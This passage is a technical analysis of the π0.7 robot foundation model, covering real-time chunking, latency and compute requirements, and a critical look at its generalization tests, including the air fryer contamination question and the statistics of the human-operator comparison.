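For a second and a half, the robot follows action chunks computed from a new instruction about the fridge and old subgoal images of the sponge. Ai and colleagues do not report whether this mismatch causes problems. Since π0.7 can run without subgoal images, the program could drop the old ones as soon as the instruction changes. In the published pseudocode, the robot waits only at the start of a task, for the first subgoal images and the first action chunk.

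The timing depends on the control rate:

| | Most robots, 50 commands per second | UR5e pair, 20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full chunk of 50 commands | 1 s | 2.5 s |
| 15 commands | 0.3 s | 0.75 s |
| 25 commands | 0.5 s | 1.25 s |
| Commands sent while π0.7 computes for 38 ms | 2 | 1 |
| Commands sent while π0.7 computes for 127 ms | 7 | 3 |

The 38-millisecond figure is for the smallest configuration, with three cameras and no image history or subgoal images. Ai and colleagues do not say whether the 127 milliseconds include classifier-free guidance, which needs predictions with and without the metadata. They limit the extra computation by packing both versions into one sequence, as two branches that cannot attend to each other. They do not report the speed of the high-level policy.

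### From a command to a motor

In joint mode, the PD controller turns each target angle $q^{\star}$ into a motor torque $u$:

$$u = K_p\,(q^{\star}-q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle and $\dot q$ is its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards the target, and the second damps its motion. For example, with made-up gains of $K_p=100$ and $K_d=2$, a joint that is 0.02 radians short of its target and turning at 0.5 radians per second gets a torque of $2-1=1$ newton-meter.

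The controller has no information about the task, so if no new command arrives, it keeps the last target and the arm comes to rest near it. If a new command suddenly puts the target 0.2 radians away, the torque in the example jumps from 1 to 19 newton-meters and the arm jerks. Smooth motion therefore depends on a steady stream of commands, each close to the one before.

### Pauses and jerks

The simplest way to run a model like π0.7 is to stop the robot during each computation. At 127 milliseconds per chunk, a robot that carries out 25 commands at a time would stand still for 20% of the task, and one that carries out 15 would stand still for 30%. The pauses also make the robot's movements differ from those in the recordings the model learned from.

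Starting the next computation early avoids the pauses but can cause a jerk. Suppose the arm has to reach past a milk carton, and its current chunk takes it past the left side. π0.7 computes the next chunk from images taken while the arm is still in front of the carton, and this chunk goes past the right side. When the new chunk is ready, the arm is 5 centimeters left of center, but the chunk's next command is for a point 5 centimeters right of center. The target moves 10 centimeters in a fiftieth of a second, or 5 meters per second.

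*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that either chunk would have been fine by itself, and only the switch between them causes the problem. Averaging the two chunks removes the jump but steers the arm into the carton.

### The original real-time chunking

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced real-time chunking (RTC), which makes each new chunk continue the motion already under way. RTC treats this as inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture so that it fits the rest. The known part is the commands the robot will carry out while the model computes the new chunk, and the model fills in the commands that follow.

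At every denoising step, the program estimates the finished chunk, $\hat A = A^{\tau}+(1-\tau)v$, and adds a correction to the velocity $v$:

$$v' = v + w(\tau)\,\big[W\odot(A_{\text{old}}-\hat A)\big]^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \hat A}{\partial A^{\tau}}$$

The bracket measures how far the estimate is from the old chunk $A_{\text{old}}$. The derivative gives the effect of the noisy mixture on the estimate, so the correction pushes the mixture towards agreement with the old chunk. The factor $w(\tau)$ sets the strength of the correction. It would be infinite at the first step, so the researchers cap it at 5. Without a low enough cap, the generated motions diverged.

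The weights $W$ determine how strictly each command must match. For a 50-command chunk with a delay of seven commands and 25 carried out per chunk, they are:

| Command in the new chunk | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
| 17 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.002 |
| 26 to 50 | 0 |

The last 25 commands in the new chunk have no counterpart in the old one. The gradual fade helps because matching only a few commands often isn't enough to keep the new chunk on the same side of the carton as the old one.

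Black, Galliker and Levine tested RTC with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. They ran 480 episodes, some with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. RTC worked equally well at all three delays. When the robot instead paused for each chunk, it got steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging chunks failed with the added delay, because the arms shook so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

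RTC had the highest throughput at every delay, though its lead was statistically significant only with the added delays. It finished tasks sooner even when the researchers subtracted the pauses from the other robot's time, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. Its final score was much higher on the match task, the only one that did not allow a second try.

Computing the derivative takes time, which adds to the delay the method is meant to cope with. It raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measured a larger increase for the same model, to 1.79 times the normal time.

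### Learning to continue a motion

π0.7 uses a later version of RTC, by Black, Ren and colleagues, that moves the work into training. It relies on the action expert's ability to give each of its 50 tokens a different noise level. One training example works as follows:

1. The program picks a random delay, from 0 to 12 commands for π0.7. Suppose it picks seven.
2. It leaves the first seven commands exactly as they are in the recording and marks them as finished, with $\tau=1$. It mixes the other 43 with noise as usual.
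3. The loss counts only the 43 noisy commands.

The action expert thus learns to continue a motion from its first few commands. When the robot runs, the program fills the start of the new chunk with the commands the robot is about to carry out. If these already veer to the left of the carton, the rest of the chunk also passes on the left, because nearly all the recordings that began this way did. The method needs no derivative and no extra computation.

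In simulated fast physical tasks such as catching and balancing, the trained version did better than the original at delays of two or more commands, and the gap widened as the delay grew. At delays of zero and one it did very slightly worse, probably because it got less training on the first commands of a chunk.

Black, Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.6 to build boxes and make espresso. The round trip to a remote GPU took 108 milliseconds with training-time RTC and 135 with the original version. The two versions were about equally successful and fast on these tasks, and both were faster than pausing, although the paper's introduction claims improved performance. The real-robot evidence therefore suggests that training-time RTC saves computation without making the robot worse.

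However, it is less flexible, because it matches only the commands that are certain to run, without the gradual fade, and developers have to choose the range of delays in advance. For π0.7, the maximum delay is 240 milliseconds on most of the robots and 600 milliseconds on the UR5e pair.

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared both versions with other methods under the same conditions. One of them, A2C2, uses a small extra network to correct every command with the newest camera images. These are approximate success rates on LIBERO's simulated tasks, with the small model SmolVLA:

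| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 commands |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Original RTC | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time RTC, delays up to 4 in training | 57% | 33% |
| Training-time RTC, delays up to 8 in training | 60% | 25% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The first column is odd because the robot carried out all 50 commands of each chunk, so with no delay the original RTC had nothing to match and should have scored the same as no correction. The models probably differed in some other way, so the drop from one column to the next is more informative than the scores themselves. A delay of 20 commands is also far longer than usual for π0.7. Even so, the results show that continuing a motion smoothly is not enough when the delay is long. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also reports large losses for both versions of RTC at high delays.

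### How old the information is

RTC joins chunks smoothly, but the robot still acts on old images. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, define staleness as the average time between taking an image and carrying out a command based on it. For a robot that carries out $s$ commands per chunk with a delay of $d$ commands, it comes to

$$\frac{s-1}{2}+d$$

commands. With a computing time of 127 milliseconds, π0.7's average is 0.28 seconds if the robot carries out 15 commands per chunk and 0.38 seconds if it carries out 25. For the UR5e pair, the averages are 0.5 and 0.75 seconds. Carrying out 15 commands instead of 25 saves as much staleness as cutting the computing time from 127 to 38 milliseconds, namely five commands.

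Delay hardly matters when the robot handles something that stays still, such as a fridge. Wen and colleagues ran π0.5 in simulation on objects that moved at 10 centimeters per second, with the robot pausing to wait for each chunk of actions. A delay of 100 milliseconds lowered success at placing a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. With almost motionless objects, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the results by only a few percentage points.

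Computing while the robot moved raised success rates close to the no-delay level for dropping an object into a moving basket and opening a moving drawer, which are tasks where pauses are the main problem. With a 200-millisecond delay, it did not reliably help with placing or picking up the bowl, because those tasks depend on knowing where the target is now. π0.7's published tests mostly involve objects that stay still until the robot touches them, so they provide little evidence about this weakness.

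The subgoal images get much older. In the fridge example, the robot uses them until 6.5 seconds after the world model received the camera images they were generated from. If someone moves a plate in the meantime, the cameras show π0.7 the plate's new position, but the subgoal images may still show the gripper reaching for the old one. A program could compare the current camera images with the earlier ones and replace the subgoal images before the timer runs out, though replacing them would take at least 1.25 seconds.

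### Other ways to keep up

Several groups proposed alternatives in 2026. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* restores the gradual fade to the training-time version. In *FluentAct*, Bao, Shang and colleagues generate pairs of possible continuations during training and teach the model to prefer the one with the smaller jump between chunks, which reduced the jump by 21.3% on LIBERO.

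Other developers run the fast and slow parts of a model separately. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), the action network takes 35 milliseconds and does not wait for the VLM, which takes 53 to 193 milliseconds depending on its size. At first, this arrangement did slightly worse than having the action network wait. It no longer did worse once the developers also trained the action network on outdated VLM results, which raised success by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

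*πR²* (Park and Tulsiani, 2026) gives the action network fresh joint readings for every denoising step, while the image features update in the background. On NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, this allowed 25 updates per second, about four times as many as before. Fresh joint readings can reveal that the gripper has hit something, but not that a plate has moved. Adapting the method to π0.7 would require changing the network, because π0.7 processes joint positions through its slow backbone.

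### Five or six data-center GPUs

The three networks have about 23 billion parameters in total. All the published speeds come from NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU.

The world model needs four H100 GPUs. Generating a set of images involves nearly 10,000 tokens and 25 denoising steps, and each step has to finish within 50 milliseconds. To meet that limit, Ai and colleagues split each large matrix multiplication across the four GPUs, store each number in 8 bits and use a faster form of attention.

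The paper states that the other two models, π0.7 and the high-level policy, "use a single NVIDIA H100 GPU for inference". This could mean one GPU for both or one for each, so the total is five or six. Both models would fit on one GPU, since at 16 bits per parameter they take up roughly 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. π0.7 also keeps its GPU busy at most 42% of the time, when it spends 127 milliseconds on a chunk every 0.3 seconds. But the high-level policy generates its instruction token by token, and if the two shared a GPU, a chunk that came due during that process could arrive late.

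The world model in the fridge example runs for 1.25 seconds out of every 5.25, so three or four robots might share one set of four GPUs if their requests were well spaced. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a system that serves about twenty robots from one GPU, though it runs only VLAs and no image generator. A user can also leave out the world model, which saves at least two-thirds of the GPUs, but the robot then performs worse on unfamiliar tasks.

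### Reaching the robot over a network

Few mobile robots could carry five H100s, so the commands normally have to cross a network. In the original RTC tests, the GPU was in the same building and connected by cable. The network, image resizing and other overhead still added 42 milliseconds on mobile robots and 11 on stationary ones. If π0.7's 127 milliseconds don't include this overhead, a mobile robot would wait about 169 milliseconds, or nine commands, which is within the range π0.7 was trained for.

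Network delay varies more over wireless links. Agouzoul cites estimates for 4G of about 70 milliseconds to a nearby server and 270 over a slow cloud connection. The slow connection's delay alone exceeds the 240-millisecond limit that π0.7 has on most of the robots.

A robot that carries out 25 commands per chunk still has 25 left when the next computation starts, enough for half a second. If the next chunk takes between 240 and 500 milliseconds to arrive, the robot keeps moving, but π0.7 was not trained to join chunks after such a delay. After 500 milliseconds the commands run out. Ai and colleagues do not describe what the robot does then. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a sensible precaution, in which a separate program on the robot sends out the stored commands at a fixed rate so that a slow reply cannot block the controller.

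Most of the customers' robots Physical Intelligence presents, in places from Japan to Switzerland, received their commands from the cloud. Some early users of the company's paid service have already had trouble with poor connections.

Running the model on the robot removes the network delay, but onboard computers are slower and drain the battery, as *VLA-ULAP* (2026) notes. Wen and colleagues compared the options for π0.5, using measured computing times and assumed network delays. The simulated task was to place a bowl on a plate moving at 7.5 centimeters per second, with the best settings for each system:

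| Where the model runs | Delay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson AGX Thor) | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Nearby computer over Wi-Fi 7 (RTX 4090) | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server over 5G (H100, five requests per second for each robot) | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Distant cloud server (H100) | 218 ms | 41.5% |

A nearby computer performed best, and the distant H100 server performed worst despite its powerful GPU. π0.7 is larger than π0.5 and may also have to process past frames and subgoal images, so it would probably run more slowly on the robot's own computer. This strengthens the case for a nearby server.

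## What the generalization tests show and what explains them

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot's task, surroundings and body can change together, which makes it hard to identify what the robot has to adapt. For example, a robot that opens an unfamiliar fridge in an unfamiliar kitchen, with arms it has never used for the job, has generalized in three ways at once. If it fails, it is hard to tell which change caused the failure. Ai and colleagues' evidence for π0.7 is therefore easiest to judge as four separate claims.

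| Claim | What is new | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Following new instructions | The wording, or what the person wants done | Unusual phrases, reversed tasks, 14 household scenarios |
| Working in new rooms | The furniture, objects and layout | The same 14 scenarios |
| Moving a skill to another robot | The robot's body | Four object tasks, folding towels and shirts |
| Combining skills into a new task | The task itself, on any robot | Short tasks such as scooping rice, longer ones such as loading an air fryer |

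The company calls the last of these "compositional generalization" in its announcement. It is the hardest to test, because the researchers have to know what the training data does and doesn't contain.

### Fourteen scenarios in six rooms

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on new instructions in new rooms, running 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that do not appear in its training data. In each scenario, the robot received three to six instructions that led to a goal, such as a tidier room or a wiped-up spill. The rooms were messy, so the robot could have done many other things. π0.7 followed significantly more of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6. The researchers describe its success rate as high but do not give the number in the text.

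The rate counts individual instructions, so it can be higher than the share of jobs finished. If each success were independent, a robot that follows 90% of its instructions would finish only about half of the six-step sequences.

Following the instructions was probably harder than working in unfamiliar rooms. Black and colleagues had built π0.5 a year earlier to work in unfamiliar homes, and it did, but it performed significantly worse than π0.7 in this test. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from following instructions better, which is consistent with π0.7's better results on unusual phrases and reversed tasks. Running the same 14 sequences in a kitchen from the training data would show how much the new rooms matter.

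Another survey titled *Physical AI* (2026), separate from Gao and colleagues' survey, lists abilities that a test of generalization should cover. These include picking the intended object from among others, which the messy rooms require, and revising a plan after a disturbance, such as someone moving a plate halfway through the task. None of π0.7's published generalization tests deliberately includes a disturbance.

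### Moving object tasks between robots

For the claim about new robots, Ai and colleagues tested each task on a robot for which they had no recordings of that task. The gap between the robots widens from one row to the next:

| Task | Robots in the recordings | Test robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | Several types: mobile, stationary and single-arm | Small stationary robot with two arms | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
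| Put a pouch in a backpack; nest food containers and stack their lids | UR5e pair | Small stationary robot with two arms | π0.5 did very poorly, π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Put two shirts in a grocery bag | Small stationary robot with two arms | Single UR5e arm | π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 |

π0.6 could already transfer a skill from the large UR5e pair to a much smaller robot, and π0.7 did better only where the robots' bodies differed most. The table-setting task may be easier than it looks, because its recordings include stationary robots and Ai and colleagues do not say how much these differed from the test robot.

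The researchers see signs that π0.7 finds new strategies to suit a new body. When operators recorded the bagging task, they held the bag open with one arm and put the shirts in with the other. On the one-armed UR5e, π0.7 picked up the shirts and bagged them with a single arm. The two-handed method was never an option on this robot, but the result still shows that the model kept working when half of the recorded motion was impossible and no second gripper held the bag open.

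### Folding a shirt with heavier arms

Folding laundry requires a sequence of precise grasps, so it is a harder skill to transfer between robots. Most of the company's folding recordings come from small two-armed robots, and none come from the two UR5e arms. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, they stand at the sides of the table, and their grippers are less precise. π0.7 still folded towels and shirts with them, and did significantly better with generated subgoal images than without.

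π0.7 also gripped the cloth differently from the small robot's operators, who often tilt the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it. With the UR5e pair, the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better. Ai and colleagues do not trace where this grip came from, but the model may have picked it up from UR5e recordings of other tasks, such as packing the backpack. If so, it combined a series of folds from one robot with a grip from another, which would be a good example of composition.

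Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with ten human operators from the most experienced 2% of its staff, who had an average of 375 hours of practice steering robots. All ten operators knew the small robot well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e pair. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, under the same time limit and scoring rules as π0.7.

An attempt could earn six points, one for each of three folds and up to three for the quality of the result. Only a full six counted as success. Together with the published averages, this rule reveals how the failed attempts went:

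| | Average progress | Success rate | Average progress in failed attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% | 28% |

π0.7 and the operators had almost the same success rate, but π0.7's failures seem to have been worse. π0.7 earned full points on 80% of attempts and averaged 85.6% overall, so its other attempts averaged $(85.6-80)/20=28\%$. Operators who failed got about half the points.

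### How certain the comparison is

Ten operators with three attempts each make 30 attempts, but no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, since 24 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. Similarly, no whole number of points out of 180 gives the progress figure of 90.9%. Both figures fit 31 attempts, with 25 successes and 169 out of 186 points, so perhaps one operator made an extra attempt.

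Ai and colleagues do not state how many attempts π0.7 made. If the scorers gave only whole points, its figures fit 15 attempts (12 successes and 77 out of 90 points) or 30 attempts (24 successes and 154 out of 180 points), but not 10, 20 or 25.

With a success rate of 80% over 30 attempts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{30}}\approx 0.073$$

or about seven percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method for small samples, runs from 63% to 90%. With only 15 attempts, it would run from 55% to 93%. The difference between two groups of 30 has a margin of about 20 points in either direction. If the operators' true success rate were 15 points higher than π0.7's, a study of this size could easily have missed it. The margin is wider still if the three attempts by one operator tend to resemble each other.

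The paper's word "comparable" is therefore fair, but the claim in the company's announcement that π0.7 "actually matches" the operators is stronger than the data support.

The study favored the humans in one respect, because they could learn from their first attempt before making the second and third, while π0.7's parameters stayed the same. The success rate on first attempts alone would be a better test of transfer, but the paper does not report it.

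The result could be useful even if π0.7 is somewhat worse than the operators. Demonstrations are cheap to record on a light, easily steered robot but expensive on a heavy industrial arm, so a company that can transfer skills from the light robot to the arm needs fewer recordings on the arm.

### New tasks, short and long

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on two groups of tasks for which the company had not deliberately collected robot data. The model could do the short tasks, such as wiping a ruler, pressing the plunger of a French press or scooping rice into a cooker, from a simple instruction.

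These tasks probably test new objects more than new combinations of skills. Wiping a ruler is a lot like wiping a counter, and pressing a plunger is a single downward push. Scooping rice comes closest to a combination, since the robot has to pick up the scoop, fill it and empty it into the cooker.

The longer tasks take up to five minutes. In one, the robot puts a sweet potato into an air fryer. In another, it empties eight fake fries from an air fryer onto a plate. In the longest, toasting half a bagel, the robot has to open a toaster oven, insert the bagel, close the door, turn the knob, fetch a plate from a cabinet, take out the toast and serve it.

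π0.7 could not do these from a single instruction. When the researchers asked it to load the air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts and did not finish. They then coached it: a person gave step-by-step instructions as the robot worked, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". π0.7 did much better with coaching, and better still when it also had generated subgoal images. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly even with coaching, so π0.7 must contribute something that the instructions alone do not supply.

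A coach also contributes a lot by deciding which steps the task needs, putting them in order, and judging when each is finished. If the robot fails at a step, the coach may be able to repeat the instruction. For example, if a task has five steps and the robot succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes all five in 59% of runs. Allowing one retry of each failed step, with the same chance of success, raises that to 95%. Ai and colleagues do not say how often coaches repeated or reworded an instruction.

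### Replacing the coach

The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 on the coaching sessions. This copy serves as a high-level policy that generates instructions in place of the coach, and the original π0.7 carries them out.

They did this for five tasks: the three appliance tasks, scooping rice, and moving food from the microwave to the fridge. The automatic version did roughly as well as the coached one on all five. Nobody had to steer the robot or record new motions, so this is much easier than teaching a task by teleoperation.

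By this stage, however, the task is no longer new to the system as a whole, because the high-level policy has trained on examples of it. Only the part that generates the motion has not. Ai and colleagues do not state how many sessions they needed or report trying the trained policy with a different air fryer or in another kitchen. The experiment therefore shows that the system can learn a task without training its motion-generating part on that task, which is different from doing the task without having learned it.

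### The jump from 5% to 95%

Press coverage of the air fryer task often cites a large improvement from better prompting. *Physical Intelligence Unveils π0.7, a Steerable Robot Foundation Model*, an AI-written Machine Herald article, reports that π0.7's success rate rose from about 5% to 95% after half an hour of work on the prompt, and attributes the figures to TechCrunch. They appear in neither the π0.7 paper nor the company's announcement, and are reported without the number of trials or a definition of success.

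Machine Herald also describes the improvement in two ways. Its summary attributes it to "plain-language coaching", while the body of the article says people adjusted how they explained the task to the model. Coaching means giving instructions throughout a run, but adjusting the explanation could mean finding a better prompt before the run starts. The figure is too vague to be a measurement of either.

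If it is roughly right, it would be a reason for caution about the other results, because the same model could score very badly or very well depending on how the prompt was worded. A published success rate would partly reflect how long the researchers spent on the prompt. Ai and colleagues do not say how they chose the instructions for their tests.

The π0.7 paper summarizes its success rates as often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Failures are therefore often more than twice as common on the new tasks and pairings.

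### Had π0.7 already seen an air fryer?

The case for compositional generalization can be set out as an argument in four steps:

1. The company collected no recordings of the task.
2. The task is therefore new to the model.
3. The model succeeds at it.
4. It must therefore have combined skills that it learned from other tasks.

For the air fryer, the first step is true in the sense that the company never set out to record robots loading one. But after a lot of searching, its researchers found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer in a home. One is labeled as pushing the basket in, and the other as putting the basket at the left end of the counter. The researchers also found relevant recordings of a Franka arm, a common research robot, in the public dataset DROID.

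The company calls these recordings "quite different" from what its own robot does in the test. The Decoder looked at the DROID clip and disagreed. The arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is structurally very close to loading a sweet potato. The Decoder compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where test questions or near copies of them appear in the training text.

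Set against the four scored steps of the test, the known recordings cover a lot:

| Step | Closest recording | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | Franka arm opens an air fryer drawer | Robot, setting |
| Pick up the sweet potato | Robots pick up many other objects | Object |
| Put it in the basket | Franka arm puts a bottle in the drawer | Robot, object |
| Close the air fryer | Robot pushes the basket in | Setting |

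The training data has a precedent for every step, and one clip shows most of the task. So the second step of the argument fails if "new" means that the training data contained nothing similar. Only the combination of a mobile two-armed robot, a sweet potato and the complete sequence is new. On this evidence, the air-fryer test could largely be another case of transferring a skill between robots, here from the Franka arm to a mobile robot.

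The third step is true only with help, either from a coach or from a high-level policy trained on coaching.

The robot can succeed without the model combining skills, contrary to the assumption in the fourth step. A model that has opened hundreds of drawers may open the air-fryer basket the same way, using one broad skill. When the robot uses subgoal images, some of the necessary knowledge may come from the world model's web training. In a coached run, a person puts the skills in order.

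### Is remixing enough?

Ai and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They acknowledge that their dataset is so large that they cannot definitively determine which tasks are new. A related skill may be in the data under another label, or as an incidental part of some other task. They reply that "remixing" known skills is the essence of compositional generalization. They add that the practical result is similar for the user either way, because a person can ask for a task instead of collecting data for it.

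This is a good reply to the objection that the parts are old, because combining skills always means combining old parts, but it doesn't address The Decoder's objection that the data may contain nearly the whole task. The difference would matter to someone who buys a waffle iron of an unusual design. If π0.7 really recombines skills, it should be able to work the iron as long as the handle, lid and latch each resemble something in its training data. If it depends on close precedents, its success depends on whether that data includes a robot using a similar waffle iron, which the owner has no way to find out.

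Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what to withhold. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) describes such a test on a UR5e arm. The researchers train the model only on recordings of individual skills, then test it on tasks that combine them.

π0.7's shirt-folding test has nearly the same structure. The training data contains shirt folding on other robots and other tasks on the UR5e pair, but not the two together. The company can also be fairly sure of this gap. It knows which robot made each of its recordings, whereas an air fryer can sit unnoticed in the background of thousands of kitchen scenes. The folding test is therefore better evidence of composition than the air fryer, even though the air fryer has received more attention.

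### Removing the most varied fifth of the data

Ai and colleagues also tested whether variety in the training data explains the results on new tasks. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the data with the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. They compared both with the full model on some of the short new tasks. The version without the most diverse data did significantly worse than the other two on every task. Since both reduced versions had the same amount of data, the difference between them must come from which data was removed.

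This result supports the company's view that variety drives generalization, but it does not show whether the model combines skills or relies on close precedents. Both explanations predict the same result, because the most varied recordings supply more skills to combine and are also the most likely to contain, by chance, a close precedent for a test task.

Suppose the dataset contains two recordings that closely resemble a test task, like the two home recordings of the air fryer. Removing a random 20% of the data would eliminate both only about 4% of the time, while removing the most unusual 20% could easily eliminate both. A better test would remove only the recordings closest to each test task and retrain the model. If π0.7 still succeeded, it would have to be using skills learned from less similar recordings.

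The paper does not explain how the researchers measured task diversity. It also does not report training either reduced version more than once, so part of the gap could be variation between training runs.

### Architecture or training recipe

Since Ai and colleagues do not claim a new architecture, most of their experiments vary the data and the prompt instead. The table shows which parts of the design they varied, and on what kind of task:

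| Part of the design | Tested on familiar tasks | Tested on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for speed, quality and mistakes | Yes | No |
| Runs by earlier models in the training data | Yes | No |
| The most varied 20% of the data | No | Yes |
| Subgoal images, switched on or off when the robot runs | Simple tabletop instructions | Yes |
| More detailed subtask text in training | No | No |
| Size of the backbone or action expert | No | No |
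| Flow matching, gradient stop, image history | No | No |

The first row has a surprising gap: the paper does not test whether the metadata labels help with new tasks. The company's announcement names richer prompts as the key to getting compositional generalization from varied data. But the experiments that remove the labels use only laundry, espresso and boxes, all of which were in the training data. Subgoal images are the only part of the prompt that Ai and colleagues vary on new tasks. The labels may well help with new tasks too, by making it possible to train on more data.

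π0.7 appears to be almost the same network as π0.6, so its lead at bagging shirts and using appliances probably owes little to its architecture, except perhaps the image history. π0.6's larger network may have mattered more in its improvement over π0.5. π0.6 could transfer the backpack and container tasks from the UR5e pair to the small robot and π0.5 could not, but π0.6 also trained on more data.

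The architecture may still be important. The experiments did not vary the size of the network, so they cannot show how much size matters, and a smaller model might be unable to use such varied data at all.

Testing two additional models would help explain π0.7's performance on the new tasks. The first would have π0.6's network and short prompts but train on all of π0.7's data. If it did as well as π0.7, the data would explain the performance. The second would use π0.7's full recipe with π0.5's smaller network. If it did much worse than π0.7, the larger network would explain part of the performance.

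### What an outside test would need

Physical Intelligence produced all the π0.7 results itself and chose the tasks, prompts and scoring. Outside groups have had more access to its earlier models. *Evaluating pi0 in the Wild*, by Wang, Leonard and colleagues, describes how their University of Pennsylvania laboratory became an early tester of π0. They found it hard to benchmark everything a general model might be able to do, so they settled for "vibe-checking", which meant testing π0 on whatever tasks seemed relevant. The method is informal, but the people who chose the tasks did not train the model.

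*RoboDojo*, one of the larger benchmarks that appeared in 2026, tests ten robot policies on 18 real-world tasks with three kinds of robots. Each policy gets 180 trials, so an 80% success rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. The benchmark also tests human operators who had helped record its training data and had more than 1,500 hours of experience each. Their results show how well a practiced person can do with the same equipment, whereas the operators in the π0.7 study were new to their task. But *RoboDojo* trains each policy for its robots before testing, so it measures how well a model adapts more than what it can do without that training.

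*RoboColosseum* (2026) comes closer to the testing that π0.7's claims require. It connects more than 100 robots, all run by full-time evaluators, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Malaysia and China. One of its two tracks tests policies across varied tasks and places without first adapting the policies to each task.

Physical Intelligence's paid service is less suitable for checking the claims about new tasks, because customers fine-tune a model on their own recordings before they run it. Someone who uploads recordings of an air fryer can't then test whether the model could have used one without them. A customer could fine-tune on one task and test another, but the fine-tuning might weaken or improve the model's general abilities. Outsiders would need access to π0.7 as the company tested it, and they would have to keep their tasks secret until the test began.
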